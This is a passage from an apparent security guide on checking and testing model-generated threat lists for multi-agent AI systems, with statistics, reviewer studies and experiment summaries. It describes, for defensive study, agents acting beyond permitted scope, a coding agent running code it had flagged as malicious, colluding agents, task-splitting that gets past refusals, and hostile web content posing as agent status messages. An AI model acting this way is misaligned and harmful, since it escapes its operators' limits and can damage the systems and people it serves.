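Geer recommends a correction for small samples, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. The correction lowers the estimates to 377 frogs in the pond and about 59 threats. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 6 threats, so chance alone could put the total anywhere from 48 to about 71.

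#### Why shared sources make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that finding a threat on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of threat lists. The experts have read OWASP's documents, and the model was probably trained on them too. Both will find the familiar threats more easily, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, because the formula divides by the overlap.

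In this invented case, half of the threats are familiar from public lists and half depend on local facts about the company.

| | Familiar threats | Local threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that exist | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by the model | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Found by the experts | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Found by both | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The two lists and their overlap are the same size as before, so the estimate is again 60 threats, with 12 missing. But there are actually 80, and 32 are missing, all of them local. The estimate is too low because the experts, like the model, were better at finding familiar threats. They found 40% of the familiar ones and 20% of the local ones. If the eight local threats they found had been 40% of the local total, there would have been 20 local threats, and the estimate of 60 would have been right.

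Estimates of the number of defects were also generally too low in tests on documents with known defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected, each with 15 to 29 defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough to recommend.

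A team that compares one expert list with one model list has only two "inspectors". It could instead keep the three experts' lists separate, for a total of four with the model's, and use the formula Briand and colleagues recommend, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. But the team chose its experts because they know different things, so their lists will overlap less than the formula assumes. This raises the estimate, and it's hard to say by how much.

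Replacing the experts with a second model would be worse. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Among people, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models and models from the same developer have more errors in common. Neither paper tested threat lists, but if two models missed the same threats, their lists would overlap a lot and the original list would look nearly complete.

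#### False entries and doubtful matches

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the team leaves ten false threats in the model's list, it will calculate 24 × 50 / 16 = 75 instead of 60. The team should therefore calculate the estimate after the review, using only accepted threats and counting each one once.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They estimated how often parts of the proof use parts stored in other files, and checked the estimate against a complete index. In a sample of the files, a simple text search was right about 82% of the time, and the estimate based on it was 22% too high. The 95% confidence interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, but the true number was 74,660. A narrow interval shows only that chance had little influence,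 and the assumptions behind the estimate can still be wrong.

Takamatsu and colleagues also point out that the method can't count anything that neither list could have recorded. If nobody on the panel had known about the bookkeeper's login, the overlap between the lists would not have revealed it.

The estimate also depends on which threats the team treats as the same. In the example, two fewer matches would raise it from 60 to about 69, and two more would lower it to about 53. Caseley and colleagues had this problem when they compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment to the UK's Ministry of Defence. "Exposure to excessive noise" was easy to match with "high audible noise level". Human error was harder to match, because one contractor had a single entry for it and the other had three, including inadequate training.

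Auditors compared the contractors' lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end. The midpoint figures below leave out some optional features that the ministry later dropped.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

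Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured by the end, when the contractors appeared to have found nearly all the hazards. But the contractors had already listed 56 different hazards at the midpoint, nine more than the final estimate of the total. Some hazards may have disappeared because the designs changed, and others only because a contractor combined entries or a different auditor matched entries differently in the second comparison.

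With threat lists, the estimate is most useful as a warning that threats are missing. If it is high, the team should search again, preferably with someone who knows a part of the business that the panel doesn't. A low estimate isn't a good reason to stop, because the experts and the model may just have read the same documents.

The method used to require two independent teams to each write a list, which few companies would pay for. A model can now write one of the lists cheaply, but the method works only if the experts write theirs without looking at the model's.

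### Two published expert reviews

Published threat lists often mention an expert review, but these reviews differ widely. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presents ATFAA, a framework of nine threats to AI agents drawn from published research and theoretical analysis. In one, an attacker produces so many alerts that the people overseeing the agents miss the real attack. Seven security researchers and AI practitioners from industry reviewed the draft. They commented on the categories and on whether the attacks were technically feasible and relevant to real deployments.

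The paper says that this consultation helped refine the framework, but it doesn't say what the seven experts changed, how they judged each threat or whether they rejected anything. They were reviewing a general framework, so they couldn't check whether an attacker could reach a given component in a particular company's system. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that their work is mainly theoretical and that someone still has to test the threats against real agents.

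*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) examines a specific system, an assistant on a phone or laptop that works with other agents in the cloud to book travel, order food and write messages. Three privacy specialists drew the system's data flow diagram and listed 98 privacy threats using their own extension of LINDDUN, a privacy method that, like STRIDE, sorts threats into types. Two industry practitioners then reviewed the list with them and looked for gaps in the framework.

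The review led Liao and colleagues to add 36 examples to the framework, but no new kinds of threat. They take this as a sign that the framework applies to other systems too. The lack of new kinds is weaker evidence that the list of 98 threats was complete, because the specialists had used the framework to find the threats and so were more likely to find the kinds it already covered. Liao and colleagues also don't describe the practitioners listing threats themselves before seeing the 98, and don't report how many entries the practitioners corrected or rejected. Everyone who took part in the review was directly involved in the study.

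Only nine of the 98 threats depended on the features that Liao and colleagues had added for generative AI. The other 89 fitted categories already in LINDDUN. A panel of only AI specialists could therefore be a poor choice, even for a system of AI agents.

The privacy study is a better model than ATFAA for a company that wants to check its own list, because its reviewers discussed specific threats to a specific design. However, there were only two reviewers, both practitioners involved in the study. Anyone can ask Liao and colleagues for the full list to examine it. With ATFAA, readers can judge little besides the size of the panel.

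As far as the two papers report, people wrote both lists. Liao and colleagues say they used AI tools only to improve the text of their paper, and Narajala and Narayan don't mention using a model to find threats. The reviews therefore don't show how well experts catch mistakes in a model's list.

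## How reliable the reviewers are

Researchers can measure how well people review threats only if they already know which threats on the list are real. Winnie Mbaka, Katja Tuma and colleagues have made such lists by mixing real threats with invented ones, and have asked people to tell them apart.

### Experiments with invented threats

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, tested whether a data flow diagram helps. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of actual and fabricated threats. The students thought data flow diagrams were more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between a system's parts in time order. But the extra diagram did not significantly affect how well they validated the threats. Mbaka's slides from July 2025, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*,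 describe performance with and without the data flow diagram as statistically equivalent. That is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, because it requires a separate test showing that any difference is small.

The result shows that people are poor judges of which material helps them. Reviewers may still need some picture of the system, because the diagram may only have repeated what the students could see in the sequence diagram.

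Mbaka and Tuma also wanted to know whether advice from a language model helps. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* is a registered report, meaning they published the plan before running the main experiment. It includes a pilot with 41 master's students, who first had four and a half hours of training. Each student read two scenarios, one about updating a code repository on GitHub and one about deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Each scenario came with five real threats and five false ones.

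In one of the false threats, an attacker without an account submits code to someone else's repository. Mbaka and Tuma count it as false because GitHub lets owners set rules that block such changes. But an owner has to turn those rules on, so the answer key depends partly on assumptions, even though four researchers worked on it.

The students worked in four groups with different material. The last column below shows the total of real threats they accepted and false ones they rejected.

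| Material besides the written scenario | Real threats accepted, of 10 | False threats accepted, of 10 | Correct verdicts, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Data flow diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model's advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model's advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with only the model's advice accepted more real threats than students with no extra material, but they also accepted more false ones, so their total of correct verdicts was almost the same. The advice seems to have made them more willing to accept threats without helping them distinguish real ones from false ones. Students with both the diagram and the advice scored barely higher than the 10 correct verdicts someone would get by accepting every threat. Each group had only about ten students, so chance could explain part of these differences.

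All 21 students who consulted the model took its first answer. Ten of them were new to security, nine had attended some lectures and two had hands-on experience, so most had little basis for disagreeing. The advice came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken. In an earlier pilot, reported in *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (Mbaka, 2024), ChatGPT called false threats realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. A current model would give much better advice, so following it would do less harm, but a reviewer who always takes the first answer would still accept the model's remaining mistakes.

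The plan was to repeat the experiment with practitioners. Mbaka's slides summarise a completed four-group study under the title "Less is more". Some extra material was no better than none, adding more didn't help, and participants found diagrams and models equally useful. The slides give no figures and don't identify the participants, and they mention that most of Mbaka's research has used students. As of December 2026, no paper on the practitioner study appears to have come out, and Tuma's online list of selected publications doesn't include one. So it is still unclear whether experienced people resist bad advice better than the students did.

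### Over-reliance and its opposite

The students' behaviour is an example of over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define it as relying on a model beyond what its abilities warrant, either by accepting a wrong answer or by handing over a decision that a person should make. They stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling of trust. A reviewer who is suspicious of the model can still over-rely on it, for example by accepting its last twenty entries because the meeting is about to end.

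According to Ibrahim and colleagues, one cause is that models present invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones. Another is that people have limited time and attention and fall back on the model's answer when a task demands more than they can process. Both causes apply when an expert reads a long list of well-written threats.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good work because a machine produced it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, studied this with software repairs, a close analogue to threats. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with two possible patches, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked which patch was better. After each choice, they falsely said that a human had written one of the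 two patches and let the participants choose again.

Participants tended to switch to the other patch when they were told a human had written it, and some admitted that this was why. But most ignored the information, so the bias was not general. A team can avoid it by merging the experts' and the model's threats into one list that doesn't show who wrote each one.

Participants also preferred patches that clearly explained how they fixed the flaw. This preference is sensible if the explanation makes checking easier. But a model can explain a false threat just as clearly, so a reviewer who rewards good explanations may accept it.

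### Forty penetration testers

Penetration testers attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their work differs from reviewing a threat list, but those who use a language model also have to decide which of its suggestions to believe. In *Beyond Automation*, a study from November, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 testers by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same network.

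| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Different findings in the group | 104 | 62 |
| People with findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Candidate findings that experts had to review | 411 | 139 |
| Candidates that the experts rejected | 105 | 27 |

The model made people much more productive, but using it also led to work outside the scope, even though they had given it the limits at the start. Four people made 87% of the 505 out-of-scope attempts, but the problem affected most of the group. In one case, the model suggested a forbidden network as a possible next target, the tester picked it, and the model treated the choice as permission. Someone reviewing threats could make a similar mistake by judging whether an out-of-scope attack would work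 without checking whether it belongs on the list.

Two testers' experiences show the risk of relying too much on the model. Both received output stating that it had found no further way forward. One tester accepted this and stopped, but the other prompted the model to keep searching, and it then found another way in and reached the internal network.

#### Anchoring on what is already there

Anchoring means that the first answer people see pulls their later judgements towards it, so experts should write their own list of threats before they see the model's.

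Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same financial application. Two of the unassisted testers broke in through a network gateway. None of the assisted testers got in that way, and only one had the model try it, after choosing that route independently. The assisted group found far more overall but missed 16 of the unassisted group's findings, including ten of high severity and one critical.

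The study didn't measure anchoring directly. The model did much of the technical work, so the similar routes may reflect the model's tendencies more than the testers' psychology. Either way, a team would miss the less obvious attacks.

#### The load of a long list

Yu and colleagues' experts rejected 26% of the 411 candidates from the assisted testers and 19% of the 139 from the others. The rejection rate was only moderately higher for the assisted testers, but they produced so many more candidates that almost four times as many were rejected. At an assumed five minutes per candidate, the review would take 34 hours for the assisted testers' candidates and 12 hours for the others'. The actual review may have been slower, because the evidence for a single finding was often scattered over several of the 2,250 files from the assisted testers' sessions.

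These figures show the reviewers' workload but not how tired they became or whether their judgment got worse towards the end. Ibrahim and colleagues' point about limited attention suggests that the reviewers would become less accurate. Microsoft's testers exploited a related weakness by sending people so many approval requests that they stopped checking them.

When few entries on a long list are real, tired reviewers can carelessly reject entries as well as carelessly accept them, and an overall accuracy score would hide the careless rejections. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as real flaws below 5%. A reviewer who rejected everything on such a list without reading it would be right more than 95%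 of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Real reviews have no list of correct answers to check against, so teams often check whether two reviewers agree. But two people who each accept most entries will agree often even if they judge at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

In an invented example, reviewers A and B separately judge the same 100 threats.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
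|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 threats, so their raw agreement is 0.75. A accepts 75% of the threats and B accepts 70%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the threats, and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Chance alone would therefore produce an agreement of 0.60. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

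κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The reviewers achieved only three eighths of the possible improvement over chance, which is much less impressive than "75% agreement" sounds.

Kappa depends on the proportion of real threats in the list. If the reviewers still agreed on 75 threats but each accepted about half of the list, chance agreement and kappa would both be 0.50. Comparing the kappas of two panels is therefore misleading if one panel reviewed mostly real threats and the other reviewed a balanced list.

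Yu and colleagues had two experts rate the severity of 128 findings. They agreed on 115, or 90%, with a kappa of 0.859. Their task was easier than judging threats, because the testers had already demonstrated each finding and each of the five severity levels had a written definition. Threat reviewers have to judge from a description whether something could happen. Kappa was lower, at 0.709, when the experts classified how the model changed course after each human message, which takes more interpretation.

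#### What to do about low agreement

A low kappa doesn't show which reviewer is wrong, or that either was careless. An entry may be so vague that each reviewer pictures a different attack, they may disagree about what is in scope, or one may know something the other doesn't. In the supplier-payment system, two reviewers might disagree about the split invoices only because they make different assumptions about how agent C pays them. The engineer can look up how agent C does this.

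The direction of the disagreements helps to find their cause. In the table, A alone accepted 15 threats and B alone accepted 10, so neither was much stricter than the other. If the same reviewer had accepted all 25 disputed threats, the two would probably be using different standards, and they should agree on what "accept" means before rating more threats.

Yu and colleagues brought in a third expert, then settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote. This is reasonable for severity, which is partly a judgement, but it works less well for facts. Two people who assume the system has a vector database can outvote the engineer who knows it doesn't. The reviewers should first ask what fact would settle the question and who can look it up. If nobody can, they should have the threat tested. They should also keep the original ratings, because a list of only the final verdicts makes it look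 as if everyone agreed.

Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. Two reviewers with the same training may accept the same false threat for the same reason, which raises their kappa.

### Models as first reviewers

If the list is too long for the experts, a team can have a model review it first. This is cheap; in the penetration tests, using the model cost about 5% of what the testers earned. A model also doesn't get tired, and it can check every entry against the same questions, although its answers may vary between runs.

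Agarwal used models this way for another related task, finding flaws in software. Some models argued that a suspected flaw was real while others tried to refute it. In the first round, the refuting models saw the claim but not the argument for it, so that the argument wouldn't sway them. In the second, one of the three refuting models saw a full account of the analysis so far, one saw only the claim and one saw a selective summary. Over 31 days, this process removed about 135 of 171 suspected flaws, leaving about 36 that Agarwal counts as validated. That would save human reviewers a lot of reading.

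But the models also agreed unanimously on wrong answers. Ten of them, including a more capable one acting as arbiter, confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the program reacts to malformed ones. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist. In another case, the models unanimously rejected a flaw in an image-colour library, but the flaw was real and later received an official vulnerability number. Nobody would have learned of that mistake if the models' verdict had been final.

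#### Shared blind spots

A model that judges threats was probably trained on much the same texts as the model that listed them. If the model that listed the threats adds a vector database because many agent systems have one, the judging model may rate the entry as plausible for the same reason.

Models may also agree too readily. Agarwal cites research by Jain and colleagues in which model judges recognised 96% of correct answers but fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Suppose a judge with those rates reviewed the 50 generated threats in the earlier example, of which 28 were valid and 22 weren't. It would keep about 27 valid threats and at least 16 false ones. The share of valid threats would rise only from 56% to about 62%, and the experts would still have more than 40 entries to read.

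Adding judges doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each give the wrong verdict on 20% of the threats. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the threats and both are right on 64%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every threat but are still wrong on 20%. Real models fall somewhere in between. In research that Agarwal cites, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

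Using a model from a different company helps somewhat. Agarwal's outside critic removed about five candidates that the other models had let through, or about 3% of all rejections. It also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that models from a single family had approved.

#### Agreement with human experts

Models can agree with each other and still disagree with people who know the system, so their verdicts need to be compared with those of experts or with known answers. The results so far are mixed. In Mbaka's pilot, ChatGPT failed to reject false threats. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compared models' decisions on how urgently to handle known vulnerabilities with reference decisions. Every model overstated severity more often than it understated it, and only Gemini gave more correct ratings than wrong ones. The instructions may affect these ratings, because when Agarwal's models had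 to argue against a finding, they lowered its severity score in eight of nine cases. Leo and colleagues had a panel of models grade ThreatForest's threats, but human experts hadn't yet confirmed the grades.

Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and neither *Prompting the Priorities* nor Mbaka's pilot tested threats to multi-agent systems, so a team should test the model it uses as a judge. Two experts and the model can separately rate the same sample of, say, 50 threats. The team can then compare the model's kappa with each expert to the kappa between the two experts. If the experts' kappa is only 0.375, they should agree on their rating standards before attributing disagreements to the model's errors.

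Even a judge that passes this test is safer for sorting the list than for deleting entries. It can group likely duplicates and flag threats that name components the system doesn't have, while the experts read the most doubtful entries first. The experts should also read a random sample of the entries the judge would reject, because any real threats it wrongly rejects will be among them.

### Countermeasures

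The easiest step is to have each reviewer rate the threats before any discussion, without seeing the model's verdict or the other reviewers' ratings. Otherwise kappa means little, since reviewers may be copying each other's answers. The direct evidence for keeping reviewers apart comes from models rather than people. Agarwal cites experiments in which a model reviewing work in a fresh session did better than one that continued in the session where the work began. Agarwal's own process also kept reviewers apart, but no one ran it without that separation to see how much it helped.

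Reviewers can also write down their reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that extra effort built into a system changes how much people rely on it. But the students' pilot is a reason not to expect too much from this. The students had to justify every threat they accepted, and the group with the diagram and the model's advice still accepted 74% of the false ones. All four groups had to give reasons, so we can't tell from the pilot whether they would have done worse without that requirement.

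Asking for a specific fact is probably better than asking for a general justification. The engineer can check a claim like "B accepts change requests from A without contacting the supplier", whereas "Attackers often target shared memory" would fit almost any system. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend linking each finding to its evidence, after their experts had to piece that evidence together from many files. Asking reviewers to give reasons for rejections as well keeps them from saving work by rejecting everything when they are tired.

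Short batches are a reasonable response to fatigue, but the evidence for them here is indirect. It comes from the general finding about limited attention and from Microsoft's experience with approval requests, not from a comparison of long and short threat reviews. At five minutes per threat, a batch of ten takes 50 minutes. Giving each reviewer the threats in a different order takes no extra effort and keeps the same entries from always coming last, when reviewers are tired.

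Finally, the team can mix known false threats into the list. Mbaka and Tuma's experiments show that this can measure how often people accept false threats, although they didn't test whether it makes people more careful. The planted threats have to be plausible. An attack on a database that the supplier system doesn't have would work well, but only if it is described in as much detail as the real entries. The team should tell reviewers that the list contains planted threats, but not which ones.

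Suppose a reviewer accepts four of ten planted threats. The best estimate is that the reviewer accepts 40% of false threats like these, but with a sample of only ten, the true rate could be from about 17% to 69%. That is too imprecise to rank reviewers, but enough to show that the list needs a second reading. Spreading the planted threats over all the batches also lets the team see whether reviewers accept more of them towards the end.

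To check whether a reviewer rejects real threats, the team can add a few that an earlier test or incident has confirmed, because planted false threats can't show this. Someone who isn't reviewing the list should record every planted entry and remove the false ones before anyone plans a defence against them.

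## Testing and ranking the threats that pass review

Reviewers accept a threat when they judge from its description that every step could happen, but the attack may still fail when someone tries it. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of AI agents that shared out software jobs, with some agents set up to collude against the rest. The colluding agents gained no measurable advantage with any model or arrangement tested, and in one set of runs they did slightly worse than the honest agents. In another task, two agents colluded while fixing code, and the attack succeeded in 30% of runs. A reviewer reading the two descriptions would have had little reason to accept one and reject the other.

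### Four levels of evidence

The team should note how strong the evidence is for each accepted threat. The examples below use candidate (a), the false change of bank details in the supplier-payment system.

| Level of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Argument | Reviewers trace the request from the mailbox to the payment and find no check that would stop it |
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers get a similar attack to work on agents they set up themselves |
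| Demonstration on this system | Testers get a copy of the company's own agents to pay a test account |
| Recorded incident | A company reports losing money this way |

The last two levels provide different evidence. A test on the company's own system shows that the attack works there, but not that anyone will try it. An incident elsewhere shows that real attackers find the attack worth the effort, but it may have relied on permissions that this company's agents lack.

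Yang and colleagues warn that a failure shown in a controlled experiment isn't necessarily common in deployed systems. Researchers choose an experiment's agents, tools and permissions, and they may allow more access than a careful company would.

A threat supported only by argument can still deserve a defence, especially if the defence is easy to add. The team should record that nobody has tried the attack.

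### Turning a threat into a test

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) defines a test by where the hostile content enters, what the attacker wants, where testers look for an effect and how they score it. It keeps the attack text separate from this definition, so testers can try many texts against the same threat.

Two of the supplier threats could become tests. The reviewers sent threat (d), the split invoices, for testing because nobody knew how agent C enforces the €5,000 limit.

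| | (a) False change of bank details | (d) Split invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Can email the supplier mailbox, but has no login | Is a supplier in the record and can email invoices |
| Action | Requests a new account number in a supplier's name, then sends an invoice | Sends three invoices of €4,000 for one false claim |
| Observable result | The test bank receives an order to pay the new account | The test bank receives three orders, and the finance officer receives no approval request |
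| Runs | 30, restoring the supplier record before each | One if ordinary code groups the payments; 30 if C's model decides |
| If every attempt fails | These emails didn't work on this version in 30 runs | This way of splitting the claim didn't work on this version |

The team runs both tests on a copy of the system with a test bank and a test key, so that a successful attack causes no real loss.

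The access an attacker starts with can change what a test result means. In one ORBIT experiment, a coding agent already under the attacker's control succeeded in 72% of runs. That figure does not account for the difficulty of taking over the agent.

Testers can also start an attack partway along its route. Ghosh and colleagues tested a research assistant by adding hostile text to its search results, instead of writing a document that the search would reliably find. This saves effort and makes it easier to see which part stops an attack. In the supplier system, testers could give agent B a false change request directly. If B accepts it, they know that B doesn't check such requests, but not whether an outsider's email could make agent A send one, so some runs have to start at the mailbox.

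If possible, a program should be able to detect the result. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, had the code-running agent write a unique marker to a file at the point where it would have run the harmful program. They also tried having a small model classify the run logs, but it missed too many cases. For the supplier tests, checking the test bank's list of payment orders is enough.

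Each test also needs a harmless version, because if agent A can't read the test emails at all, the attack will fail for a reason unrelated to security. Triedman and colleagues checked for this problem by asking their systems to read ordinary files and web pages, which worked in 86% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

### How many runs a test needs

Because agents can respond differently to the same input, the useful result of testing an attack is its success rate over repeated runs. A single success proves that the attack is possible, but doesn't show how often it works. If it succeeds in 6 of 30 runs, the measured rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 37%.

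A test with no successes also leaves room for doubt. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

By the statisticians' rule of three, an attack that fails in all 30 runs could still have a true success rate of about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success. In one of the ORBIT experiments, several defences reduced the number of successful attacks to 0 in 160 tasks, and Hagag and colleagues still give an upper limit of 2.3%. This is higher than the 1.9% from the rule of three because their interval allows for error on both sides.

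Even a low success rate can be dangerous when attempts are easy to repeat. If 1% of false emails work, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a false account number from the first run stays in the supplier record, the second run starts from a system that the attacker has already changed. Sending the same email 30 times also tests only one wording, while a real attacker can rewrite an email that fails. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attack texts and acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. Thirty failed attempts are a reason to lower the threat's estimated likelihood, but not to delete it from the list.

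### Experiments on multi-agent attacks

Triedman and colleagues reported an early result in March 2025. They assumed an outside attacker who controls a web page or file that the agents read but doesn't control any of the agents. The attacker's content imitated the status messages that agents use to coordinate, so one agent passed the attacker's request to another as if it were part of the job. This is the "confused deputy" problem described in the first section.

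They tested three popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with ten runs for each combination of model, content and wording. The web page attack got the agents to execute harmful code in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on how the system coordinated its agents. Simple averages of the per-model rates are higher, about 49% to 77%, so the published range is approximate. Ordinary prompt injection worked in at most 1% of runs.

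The attack worked even with models that refused the same action when asked directly, so testing each agent separately would have missed it. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code on a direct request, but systems built on it ran it in 58% to 90% of the web page runs. In several cases, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote a warning, then reported success to the coordinating agent, which instructed it to run the code.

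The models are now very old, and all the tests took place in a laboratory. The tests confirm that this type of attack can work, but the rates don't apply to current systems.

#### Does the attack need several agents?

Yang and colleagues' September 2026 survey covers 197 works, 44 of them mainly about security evaluation. Most of the 44 show that an attack works on a multi-agent system, but not that having several agents makes the attack worse. Of the 21 works for which a comparison with a single agent would make sense, only six make that comparison.

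One study in the survey does make this comparison. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to teams of agents. Working alone in a web browser, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks. When a coordinator divided the work between two specialists, the rate rose to 38%, probably because each specialist saw only a harmless-looking part of the request. The team was also slightly better at ordinary tasks, so it would have looked like an improvement in a normal performance test.

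Adding agents didn't always increase harm. A coordinator with a single assistant completed only 5% of the harmful browser tasks. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, completed at most 3% in every arrangement. The attacker in these tests was the user, so the results don't show how the same teams would handle a hostile email from outside.

The later ORBIT experiments compared defences against different attackers. A model that checked each action before it happened cut the success rate of the single compromised coding agent from 72% to 12%. It made no difference against the colluding pair, because each agent's actions could look harmless on their own. A team therefore can't assume that a defence tested against one threat will protect against the other.

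#### Why success rates are hard to compare

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate themselves, but Yang and colleagues found that they count different events. Hagag and colleagues use different definitions in their two papers. In ORBIT, an attack succeeds if any agent carries out a harmful action. The earlier paper's 38% success rate covers only completed harmful tasks. In another 20% of runs, the agents took harmful actions without finishing the task, so the rate would be about 58% by ORBIT's definition.

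In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents stays the same throughout a run, so the experiments provide little evidence about systems that create new agents or admit outside ones while running.

### Twenty-two scenarios on a real research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera applied their framework to NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, and refines the summary into a report. They wrote 22 scenarios, including false financial figures, phishing links and biased medical advice. For each scenario they ran 21 attack texts five times each, for a total of 2,310 runs.

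All but three scenarios succeeded at least once. Scores run from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success). The average score for attacks hidden in search results fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, because later steps removed much of the hostile content. The average for harmful requests from the user stayed about the same, at 0.42 and 0.44.

One of the three scenarios that never succeeded was an attempt to make hostile instructions copy themselves from step to step. If the 105 runs had been independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 3%. But they used only 21 texts, each repeated five times. If repeats of a text usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to 21 independent runs, and the limit is about 14%.

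A model scored most of the scenarios as 0, 0.5 or 1. It gave exactly the same score as people on 76.8% of a sample of 99 final reports. Most disagreements were by half a point, and the model's average was slightly lower than the human one (0.27 against 0.30). This agreement is close enough to show that a defence has halved the risk, but not to rank scenarios with similar scores. ORBIT's judge agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 samples, but that check relied on one person.

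The framework left several kinds of threat untested:

- harmful use of tools, because the assistant's tools can only search and read
- manipulation over a long conversation
- attacks that depend on timing
- accidents without an attacker
- agents that pursue the wrong goal, deceive people or stop too early, which the scoring methods couldn't measure

The assistant also carries out its steps in a fixed order, so no agent decides which agent acts next. Triedman and colleagues' attack depends on changing that decision. A team with a more flexible system can reuse the test format but not the results.

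### Ranking with MATRA

Few teams can test every accepted threat, so a rough ranking helps them choose where to begin. MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues presented in May 2026, starts with the harm. For each asset, such as a database or a login, the system's owner rates as low, moderate or high the damage that would result if someone read it, changed it or made it unavailable. The analyst turns the serious cases into concrete outcomes, such as "customer data leaks from the database".

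Each outcome becomes the top of an attack tree. The next level lists all the objectives the attacker must achieve, and the level below that lists the possible routes to each objective. The attacker needs only one route per objective. The analyst rates each route by whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether existing controls would stop the attempt.

The likelihood of an objective is that of its easiest route. The likelihood of the whole outcome is that of its hardest objective:

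likelihood = the minimum, over all objectives, of the maximum over their routes.

If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the risk score is likelihood times impact, from 1 to 9.

#### How limits on access changed the scores

The table shows three high-impact outcomes from the case study of OpenClaw, the assistant on the booking platform. In each case, the agent first has to go wrong, through manipulation or its own mistake, and then has to be able to do the damage.

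| Outcome | Agent goes wrong | Agent can do the damage | Risk | Limit on access | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | High | High | 9 | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| Customer data leaks | High | High | 9 | List of permitted email recipients, and removal of data hidden in links | 3 |
| Heavy queries stop the platform | High | High | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
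| Agent corrupts bookings by mistake | Moderate | High | 6 | Read-only database access | 3 |

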